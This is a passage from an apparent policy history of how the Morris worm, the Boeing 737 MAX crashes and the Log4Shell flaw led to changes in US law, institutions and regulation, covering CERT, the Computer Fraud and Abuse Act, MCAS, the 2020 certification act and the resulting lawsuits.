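The Cornell commission concluded that Morris had acted alone. It called the worm "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*). Morris declined to speak to the commission, so it could only guess that he might have been a hacker absorbed in his creation, with no clear purpose, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. The commission also found that the worm was not the act of a criminal, but a federal jury later convicted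 him.

### Response teams without authority

Most of the people who stopped the worm were university programmers who happened to know one another. On November 8, more than 75 researchers and administrators met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, to review the incident. The proceedings credit an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, with analyzing and removing the worm. The participants wanted a permanent center where sites could report problems and get reliable fixes.

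Work on a version of that center had already begun. William Scherlis of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the internet's first network, had proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" in a memo to the agency's head. On November 14, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the two agreed to start a team there. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) gives this account and dates the public announcement to December 6. The team was called the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), and its central office became known as the CERT Coordination Center.

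The evidence that the worm caused this is strong. The agreement came 12 days after the attack, and CERT's tasks match the problems that arose during the attack. Users had not known whom to tell. Los Alamos National Laboratory had received conflicting advice about fixes and had no Unix expert on site to judge it. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the patches. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) named the worm as the type of threat the team would handle, and promised quick contact between experts, affected users and the authorities.

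Something like CERT would probably have appeared within a few years anyway. The internet had grown from about 200 listed computers in 1982 to 60,000, and intruders broke into several more sites that November and December without using a worm. Congress was also showing interest, as Representative Edward Markey's original request to GAO is dated October 14, almost three weeks before the worm. But there seems to have been no earlier plan for such a team, so the worm probably explains CERT's timing and much of its design.

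CERT started with five staff members in Pittsburgh and more than 100 specialists on call elsewhere. GAO wrote that "CERT has no authority", and that its officials knew they would have to earn enough credibility for people to follow their recommendations. Suppliers could ignore reports of vulnerabilities, and universities could leave patches uninstalled. CERT also had no mandate to hold formal investigations, unlike the federal board that reviewed Log4Shell more than 30 years later.

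The Coordination Center did gain some leverage over suppliers. Since 2000 it has generally published vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the supplier has a patch ready. A supplier that does nothing breaks no rule, but it risks leaving its customers exposed to a publicly known flaw.

Other organizations copied the model. The Department of Energy began setting up its own team in February 1989. Another worm, in October 1989, showed that the new teams coordinated poorly with each other. This was the more immediate reason that a group of teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, now usually called FIRST, in 1990. An early FIRST press pack lists teams from the US Air Force and the British government among the forum's members.

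These institutions easily meet the five-year test. DARPA expected to fund CERT for three to five years, until CERT found other support. In 2026 the CERT Coordination Center still publishes vulnerability notes, now sponsored by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. FIRST has more than 837 member teams, according to SecurityBrief Asia. It held its 38th annual conference in summer 2026, where the Software Engineering Institute also hosted a meeting of national response teams (Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency, 2026).

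### United States v. Morris

Congress passed the first federal computer-crime statute in 1984 and expanded it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, two years before the worm. At first it was unclear whether the Act covered what Morris had done. GAO pointed out in June 1989 that no federal law specifically addressed viruses or worms, and that the Act did not define "access" or "prevents the authorized use". Arguably, a program that arrived by email had used a permitted route, and one that only slowed a computer had not prevented anyone from using it.

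Prosecutors indicted Morris later that year under a clause that Congress had added in 1986. It applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and, by doing so, damages information or prevents authorized use, causing losses of at least $1,000. These included government and bank computers, and any computers involved in an offense that crossed state lines. A jury convicted Morris in 1990. *Broken* (Matwyshyn and Pell, 2019) describes the case as the first prosecution under the Act.

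Morris's appeal depended mainly on the word "intentionally" in the statute. He had meant to get into other people's computers, but the overload was a mistake. If the government had to prove that he intended to stop people from using their machines, the conviction would be hard to uphold. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the damage. The government replied that it applied only to the access, because a comma separated the two.

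The judges looked at how Congress had written the law because they did not think a comma could settle the matter. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and again for the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the wording on access. Morris argued that other clauses in the Act repeated the mental requirement only because they required a different state of mind for each part, whereas here a single word could cover both. But the 1984 version had repeated the same word, which undercut his explanation.

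Morris had better evidence in the committee reports. The Senate report said the clause was for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House report called the offense "malicious damage". The court dismissed these as isolated remarks and held that the government had to prove only that he intended to break in, not that he intended to cause damage. This was a defensible reading of the text, but it made a felon of anyone who broke in out of curiosity and accidentally caused costly damage.

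Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, which the clause did not punish. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network could send mail to other machines. The court answered that he had exploited flaws in the mail program and the user lookup program to enter computers where he had no account, instead of using the programs to send mail or look up users, and that the worm had guessed other people's passwords.

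The trial judge had sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision, with no prison time. The case established that the existing Act covered self-spreading programs, that an intruder could be guilty without intending any damage, and that using a program's flaws to get in could count as unauthorized access even if the program was open to everyone.

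### How Congress and the Supreme Court changed the Act

In 1994 Congress rewrote the damage clause that the ruling on intent had interpreted, focusing it on the offender's state of mind. It wanted prosecutors to be able to charge employees who sabotaged computers they had permission to use, which the old clause did not allow. But the new wording no longer covered intruders who caused damage through carelessness. Congress restored that offense in 1996 as a misdemeanor, which carries a lower maximum penalty than a felony.

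| Who caused the damage, and how | 1986 clause | 1994 clause | 1996 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, on purpose | Felony | Felony | Felony |
| Intruder, recklessly | Felony | Misdemeanor | Felony |
| Intruder, carelessly | Felony | No crime | Misdemeanor |
| Authorized user, on purpose | No crime | Felony | Felony |
| Authorized user, recklessly | No crime | Misdemeanor | No crime |
| Authorized user, carelessly | No crime | No crime | No crime |

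The substance of the 1996 scheme is still in force, though Congress renumbered the clause in 2008, according to the amendment notes to *18 U.S.C. · Chapter 47*. An intruder is still responsible for unintended damage, which is the core of the Morris ruling.

Congress also extended the Act to almost any computer connected to the internet, which made its undefined terms more troublesome. For example, Lori Drew used a false Myspace profile to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who then killed herself. Prosecutors argued that Drew had accessed Myspace without authorization because she had broken its terms of service. A jury convicted her of misdemeanors, but in 2009 the judge set the verdict aside because such a broad reading gave people too little notice of what was criminal and the police too little guidance. Matwyshyn and Pell consider the Act beyond repair and propose rewriting its core.

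The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not "exceeded authorized access", because that phrase covers people who obtain information from files or databases that are off-limits to them, not people who misuse information they have permission to see. The decision protects many employees and website users from prosecution, but it would not have helped Morris, who broke into machines where he had no account.

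The Act is in force and in use, although by mid-1996 the US Sentencing Commission could find only 174 cases with a conviction under it.

### The suppliers of the flawed software

GAO's report criticizes software suppliers on several points. More than a month after the worm, several had reportedly not sent their customers patches for the two flawed programs. Some preferred to wait for their next regular release, which could take up to nine months. Officials at one large supplier told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 patches, and that distributing a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Most suppliers also kept their source code secret, so customers could not repair the programs themselves.

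The break-ins that followed the worm showed the harm these delays could cause. In October 1988 Berkeley had released a patch for a flaw in a file transfer program. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed it on its Berkeley machines, but it also had computers from another supplier, which had not yet produced a patch when intruders attacked.

GAO recommended that a group of federal agencies set security policy for the whole internet, including a policy on fixes. It did not propose making suppliers liable or requiring them to issue patches by a deadline. Two bills then before the House targeted attackers. The Computer Virus Eradication Act would have punished people who knowingly put harmful commands into programs, and the Computer Protection Act would have punished deliberate sabotage of computers. Both would have let victims sue the offender. Neither became law, but in 1994 Congress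 amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the transmission of harmful code and to let victims sue. The worm may have contributed to those changes, but Congress had other reasons by then, including a sharp rise in reported intrusions.

Suppliers may have escaped legal consequences partly because Morris drew the blame. The press had a culprit within days, and the university and the courts then spent two years deciding how guilty he was. In February 1989 the Internet Activities Board, a technical body, responded with a statement on the ethics of using the network. The bills fit this explanation too. But GAO and the users it interviewed described in detail how slow suppliers had been. Morris's guilt did not hide the suppliers' part in the problem, though it may have made a legal remedy against them seem less necessary.

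The nature of the network probably mattered more. No agency had the power over an operating system that the FDA had over the Therac-25, and nobody was in charge of the internet. The victims were also close to the suppliers. Berkeley distributed the flawed code, was infected by the worm, and wrote the patches. Research sites had lost only staff time and computer time, so the economic loss rule would have been an obstacle to a negligence suit. NASA's Ames Research Center put its loss at $72,500, hardly enough to justify testing that rule in court.

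By 2000 the internet had become a commercial network with hundreds of millions of users, but ordinary software still had no regulator. This suggests that the small size of the earlier research community had not been the main obstacle to regulation. In May of that year, the ILOVEYOU virus spread by email through businesses and governments around the world. Jack Brock, who had directed GAO's 1989 report, testified to Congress about the virus. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock 2000) again called for better alerts and coordination.

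Around the same time, some customers tried to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against manufacturers. In March 1999, two laptop owners filed a class action against Toshiba and NEC over faulty code in floppy-disk controllers, which they said could corrupt data. Although the case involved no attacker, Judge Heartfield refused to throw out the claims under the Act before trial in his *Order Denying Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*, and Toshiba agreed to a settlement reportedly worth up to $2.1 billion. People who had installed a new version of America Online's software brought similar claims, as well as negligence and product liability claims, in *In Re America Online, Inc. Version 5.0 Software Litigation*.

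In October 2001, Congress used the USA PATRIOT Act to bar suits under the computer-crime statute under which Morris was convicted for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", as quoted in *§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA*. Customers can still sue a manufacturer on other grounds, such as breach of contract.

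## The 737 MAX: aircraft certification after two crashes

Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell any version of its 737 airliner, whereas no regulator had examined the programs that the Morris worm exploited. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX before two nearly new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Congress already had a licensing system to amend, and it did so in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Parts of the Act address the flaw behind the crashes so specifically that the causal link between the crashes and the Act is much clearer than the one between the Therac-25 and the device law of 1990.

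### How MCAS worked

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. It certified the original 737 in 1967 and approved each later version by amending that certificate, which meant reviewing mainly what had changed. The MAX was the twelfth version, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. In some steep or tight maneuvers, the engines pushed the nose up, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the aircraft toward a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too far, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without pilot input.

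MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the direction of the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not check one reading against the other. Pilots could reverse the nose-down movement with a switch. But MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again, repeating this for as long as the false reading lasted, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for Congress.

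Boeing first intended MCAS only for unusual high-speed maneuvers. The software acted only if the aircraft was also turning hard, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights began in January 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and in March it extended MCAS to deal with that. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees per activation. Boeing also dropped the hard-turn requirement.

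These changes made relying on one sensor far more dangerous. A false reading alone could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight shortly after takeoff, and two activations in a row could tilt the stabilizer almost to its limit.

FAA standards do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. With that rating, MCAS could rely on a single sensor and still formally meet the standards.

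### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required this training. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system.

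The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the group in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. Boeing extended MCAS that same month. In November, Forkner saw MCAS act at low speed in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors later alleged that neither man corrected the record. The group approved a short computer course, and the manual did not explain MCAS. The Justice Department also accused Boeing of continuing to conceal information after the MAX entered service, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021).

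Other FAA officials, who were judging whether the aircraft was airworthy, knew that MCAS now worked at low speed. But in September 2016 the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the logic of MCAS, to Boeing's staff. According to Elias, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA first received a full explanation of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash.

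### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down during the last six or seven minutes of the flight, and the pilots, who did not know the software existed, kept bringing it back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer, and landed safely.

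About a week later the FAA ordered operators to add a procedure for this kind of fault to their flight manuals. It estimated the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, almost 27 times the level it considered acceptable, and predicted about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying because it judged that the new procedure would contain the risk until July 2019.

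The second crash came four months before that date, on March 10, 2019. One of the vanes on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 indicated that the nose was about 75 degrees too high, while the other gave normal readings. The crew knew about MCAS and switched off the stabilizer motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer back by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

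The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). This explanation fits the first crash much better than the second. The Ethiopian pilots in that crash knew about the software but still could not control the aircraft (Associated Press in Fortune, 2024).

China and the European Union grounded the MAX almost at once. The FAA followed on March 13 and did not lift its order until November 2020. The FAA's summary of the redesign (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues that Boeing had to resolve. MCAS now compares both vanes, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots must also practice the failure in a simulator.

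### What the investigators found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was one of several investigations into the MAX's certification. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities examined how the FAA had approved the flight controls. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), recommended that regulators assess each change for its effect on the whole aircraft. During certification, reviewers had considered the MAX's changes piece by piece, and Boeing had described MCAS in different documents without bringing the details together. The experts thought that FAA engineers would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully understood it.

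The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, focused on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the stabilizer moved unexpectedly, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could make it move. In a real failure, that fault also set off a stall warning and made the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all of these alerts when they estimate how quickly a pilot will respond.

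Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The report says Boeing kept this information from the FAA and its customers. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

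Much of the argument over that oversight was about delegation, which lets a manufacturer's own staff do certification work for the FAA. Federal agencies had relied on private inspectors since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA created a program under which it authorizes a whole company to run a certification unit, instead of appointing individuals. By 2021 the FAA office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees.

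Members of such a unit work for the company but are supposed to act independently of it. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's unit, almost 40 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and a quarter said they had felt it from outside their chain of command. Boeing conducted the survey after the FAA found evidence of such pressure, so both knew about it before the MAX carried its first passengers.

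A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department was more favorable, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was sound and that delegation was an essential part of it. The FAA lacked the staff to do all of the work itself, and Congress had spent years encouraging it to delegate more. The FAA's internal review in 2019 also found no violation of the certification rules, but the House staff argued that if an aircraft model could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed to change. That argument is stronger, but it does not establish that delegation was to blame, because FAA engineers with incomplete information might also have approved MCAS.

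### What Congress changed in 2020

President Trump signed the Act on December 27, 2020, as part of a large spending bill. Its main provisions match the investigators' findings closely.

| Finding | Provision of the 2020 Act |
|---|---|
| FAA staff had incomplete information about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA |
| Boeing's delegated staff felt undue pressure | The FAA must approve their appointment, and the company may not interfere with their work |
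| Boeing misjudged how pilots would react | The FAA must check assumptions about human behavior before it delegates approvals that depend on them |
| Boeing employees faced pressure when they raised concerns | Federal whistleblower protection covers employees of aircraft manufacturers |
| Boeing and the FAA assessed changes in isolation | Manufacturers must assess how significant changes affect the whole aircraft |

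The disclosure provision is the best evidence that the crashes shaped the law, because it almost defines MCAS. It covers any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and handling problems that a manufacturer has to correct with software to meet the regulations. Legislators would have had little reason to write it without the crashes. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds information about either faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

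That $1 million is small for a company of Boeing's size, which had promised Southwest a discount of the same amount on each aircraft. The duty to disclose may matter more than the fine. Boeing could previously argue that nobody had asked for a complete description of MCAS, but manufacturers must now supply such a description and update it as the design changes.

Congress also reversed its policy on delegation. A law enacted on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. The 2020 Act repealed two of that law's main provisions on delegation. Without the crashes, Congress would almost certainly have continued to encourage delegation for some years.

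The FAA can still delegate the approval of a critical design feature once it has reviewed the feature's underlying assumptions about pilots. Boeing still pays the people who do the delegated work, but managers may not pressure them or give them conflicting duties. FAA safety advisors also communicate with them directly.

The whistleblower provision extended a 2000 law that protected airline employees and contractors but did not clearly cover everyone who designed and built aircraft. In 2019, a Boeing engineer, Curtis Ewbank, had complained internally that managers rejected a backup system for detecting false sensor readings because of its cost and the training it might require. Under the Act, employees can complain to the Labor Department if a manufacturer punishes them for reporting a safety violation, and the department can order the company to reinstate them.

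### The rules on safety management and system safety

Some of the Act's other requirements had been under discussion long before the crashes. One requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the remedy works. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, already expected manufacturers to have one. The FAA began work on a rule in 2014, but when Elias wrote in September 2021 it had still not published a proposal and had relied on companies to adopt such systems voluntarily.

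The FAA issued the final rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. The crashes probably explain when the duty became binding in the United States, but not where the idea came from. The rule is too new to meet the five-year test, but the Act that required it meets the test.

A second rule, issued in August 2024, covers system safety assessments, in which a manufacturer works out how a system could fail and how severe the results would be. Congress had wanted such a rule by December 2022. It deals largely with hidden faults, which do no harm until another part fails. An industry working group had recommended many of the changes in the early 2000s, and Europe's regulator had already adopted similar standards.

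The rule on hidden faults would probably not have prevented the crashes by itself. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and Boeing's assessment was wrong because the company expected too much of the pilots. The Act's requirements on realistic pilot responses address that mistake more directly.

Like the FDA's rule on device design, these regulations govern how a manufacturer works before anyone is hurt. They do not cover its liability afterwards, which had to be resolved in the criminal case and the private lawsuits under laws that already existed.

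### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance with fraud laws. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts of two employees.

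The agreement was worth more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Boeing's airline customers were to get $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). The airlines' share, about 70 percent of the total, compensated them for financial losses that the economic loss rule would have made hard to recover in a negligence suit.

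Justice Department prosecutors negotiated the agreement without consulting the families. In February 2020 they had told a families' representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was untrue. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that relatives of the dead were crime victims under federal law, and later found that the department had violated their right to be consulted. But he held that he had no power to change the agreement.

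The agreement was two days from expiring when a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024. That May, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken its promise to set up an effective anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. On May 29, 2025, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, most of it for the families and for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant and have no independent monitor, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

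O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge on November 6, 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as FlightGlobal reports. He said he could not refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors. Some families wanted a public trial, but Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families had actively supported the deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

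The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' petitions on March 31, 2026. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the new agreement, and that the victims' rights law did not let an appeals court review whether dropping a prosecution was in the public interest. In May the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* page.

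The criminal case ended without a conviction of Boeing, and prosecutors can revive it only if the company breaks the 2025 agreement. The families' long effort helped establish that people killed by a product can be victims of a fraud on its regulator, which may be useful in a later case. But it also led to an appeals ruling that limits what victims can do once prosecutors decide to drop a charge.

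Forkner was the only person to stand trial in the United States over the crashes. Prosecutors accused him of committing fraud by deceiving the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the extension of MCAS and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. Boeing had already admitted in its own agreement that its technical pilots deceived the FAA, but that admission was not proof against Forkner, who had not made it.

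### Families, airlines and shareholders

The victims' families could sue Boeing under existing law, just as Paramjit Singh had been able to sue the maker of the heart monitor. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in the cases before a federal court in Chicago, and the families in those cases gave up claims for punitive damages. Juries then had to decide only how much Boeing should pay for each death, without examining who had designed MCAS or why.

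Boeing has settled the vast majority of the claims, mostly on secret terms. In November 2025, the first jury to decide one of the remaining cases awarded about $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. A second jury awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August, a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN's World Food Programme, in what AFP's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) describes as one of the last pending cases.

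These large awards did not change any rule about who is liable for defective software. Boeing did not contest its responsibility, so the courts in these trials did not have to decide how a jury should judge a design like MCAS.

Airlines that lost money have a harder claim. Two Norwegian Air subsidiaries accuse Boeing of misleading them into buying the MAX by overstating its safety. Their case was still before a federal court in Washington State in August 2026, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. They may avoid the economic loss rule by alleging deception rather than carelessness, but they have to prove the deception.

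Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. Delaware law makes it very difficult to hold directors liable for failing to oversee a company. Shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a major risk, or that they knowingly ignored warnings from it. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the Lion Air crash largely as a public relations problem.

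The directors settled for $237.5 million two months later. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and none of it went to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. The ruling gave boards a strong reason to keep records of how they oversee safety, but it applied a principle that Delaware's supreme court had already used in a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream.

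The decision has not made such suits easy to win. In August 2026 the same court dismissed a suit against Boeing's current and former directors and officers over the manufacturing problems that led to the 2024 panel blowout, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports.

The SEC also penalized Boeing for having misled investors after the crashes about the safety of the MAX. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The SEC used its ordinary power over statements to investors, so this case did not change the law either.

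### Crew alerts and the 2022 amendment

Congress first weakened part of the Act in December 2022. Starting that month, the original text would have barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which collects warnings in one place and shows pilots which to deal with first. Two versions of the MAX, the small MAX-7 and the large MAX-10, lacked one and were still awaiting certification.

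Boeing argued that giving these two versions a different system could confuse pilots who also flew the others. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an exemption. Congress limited the requirement to designs whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020, the day the Act became law. Boeing had applied to certify both versions before then, so it could keep their older alerting system.

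In return, Congress ordered two safety improvements for every version of the MAX, including aircraft already in service. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which checks the two physical vanes against other measurements. The other lets pilots silence false warnings of a stall or excessive speed. False stall warnings distracted both crews throughout the fatal flights, so these changes address the accidents more directly than the general requirement that Congress relaxed.

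The deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the MAX-10. One year after that, no new MAX can receive its first airworthiness certificate without the improvements. Three years after certification, nobody may operate an older MAX that lacks them. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), published that December, commits the agency to checking that Boeing sends operators instructions on time and that US airlines complete the work. An accompanying notice, the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, confirms that Boeing must bear the cost.

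Neither deadline starts until the FAA certifies the MAX-10, which it had still not done when it published the plan, almost seven years after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Airlines can install some of the changes earlier, but the law does not yet require them to.

### The Act in use

The MAX-7's certification is better evidence that the FAA applies the Act. The agency certified the plane on August 3, 2026, after almost ten years of review (FAA 2026). It had required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and it says these changes addressed requirements in the Act and recommendations from the NTSB. FAA staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, areas in which the agency had relied heavily on Boeing when it certified the first MAX.

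Boeing also had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines, because it could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. That defect was unrelated to MCAS, so the length of the review is not a good measure of the Act's strictness.

The FAA has also acted against the kind of pressure that the 2016 survey revealed. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for several violations. The agency alleged that, in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The case shows that the prohibition on interference is being enforced but has not stopped the behavior altogether.

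In 2024, Congress extended several of the Act's provisions and required members of delegated units to take yearly training in ethics and in reporting safety concerns, according to Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck, in *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives*. The Act's main provisions were still in force and in use on its fifth anniversary in December 2025, so it counts as a lasting change.

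### The 2024 door-plug failure

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Workers had reinstalled it without the four bolts meant to secure it. Nobody died, and the cause was a manufacturing error, not the aircraft's software or the FAA's approval of its design. But Boeing and the FAA were still dealing with the consequences of the two crashes, so people can easily mistake the effects of the blowout for effects of the crashes.

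The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month and sending more inspectors into the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The 2024 law also told the agency to consider the risk at factories that are increasing production, a concern much more relevant to the blowout than to MCAS. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that investors who sued over Boeing's earlier statements about safety could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

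The blowout probably also influenced the criminal case. The Justice Department's formal reason for ending the 2021 agreement was Boeing's weak program against fraud, and the underlying charge still concerned MCAS. But the agreement was about to expire, and prosecutors might have let it lapse if there had been no new and very public failure.

Airworthiness certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue them for the MAX in 2019 because of the crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft again, with the two alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA found that quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and it returned the authority in full on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). The door-plug failure probably delayed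 the return of Boeing's authority over the MAX.

Boeing's recovery of this authority does not cancel the 2020 reforms. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual finished aircraft, whereas the Act's limits on delegation mainly concern design approval. An inspector checking finished MAXs could have found that every one matched the FAA-approved design, in which MCAS relied on one sensor.

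## Log4Shell: a flaw in free software and the US response

Log4j is a free tool that records what a program is doing. Unlike the 737 MAX, it needed nobody's approval, and its makers did not know who used it. When a flaw in it, called Log4Shell, became public in December 2021, the US government responded with orders, warnings and an official inquiry. Some of the most ambitious measures had begun seven months earlier, after a different attack, and several of them have since lapsed.

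### How text in a log became a command

Most large programs keep a log of events such as logins, searches and errors, so engineers can later work out what went wrong. Programmers rarely write logging code themselves. Those who use the Java programming language often choose Log4j, which dates from 1999 and is open-source, meaning anyone may read, copy and change its code without paying.

In July 2013 a user asked for a feature that would let Log4j look up information stored elsewhere, and supplied the code. The volunteers who ran the project reviewed and accepted it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry. From then on, Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch data, possibly from another computer on the internet.

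The flaw was dangerous because logs can include text from strangers, such as whatever a visitor types into a website's search box. If an attacker entered a specially formatted address, Log4j could contact the attacker's computer, download code from it and run that code on the website's server. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the victim's end had to click on anything. Government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10.

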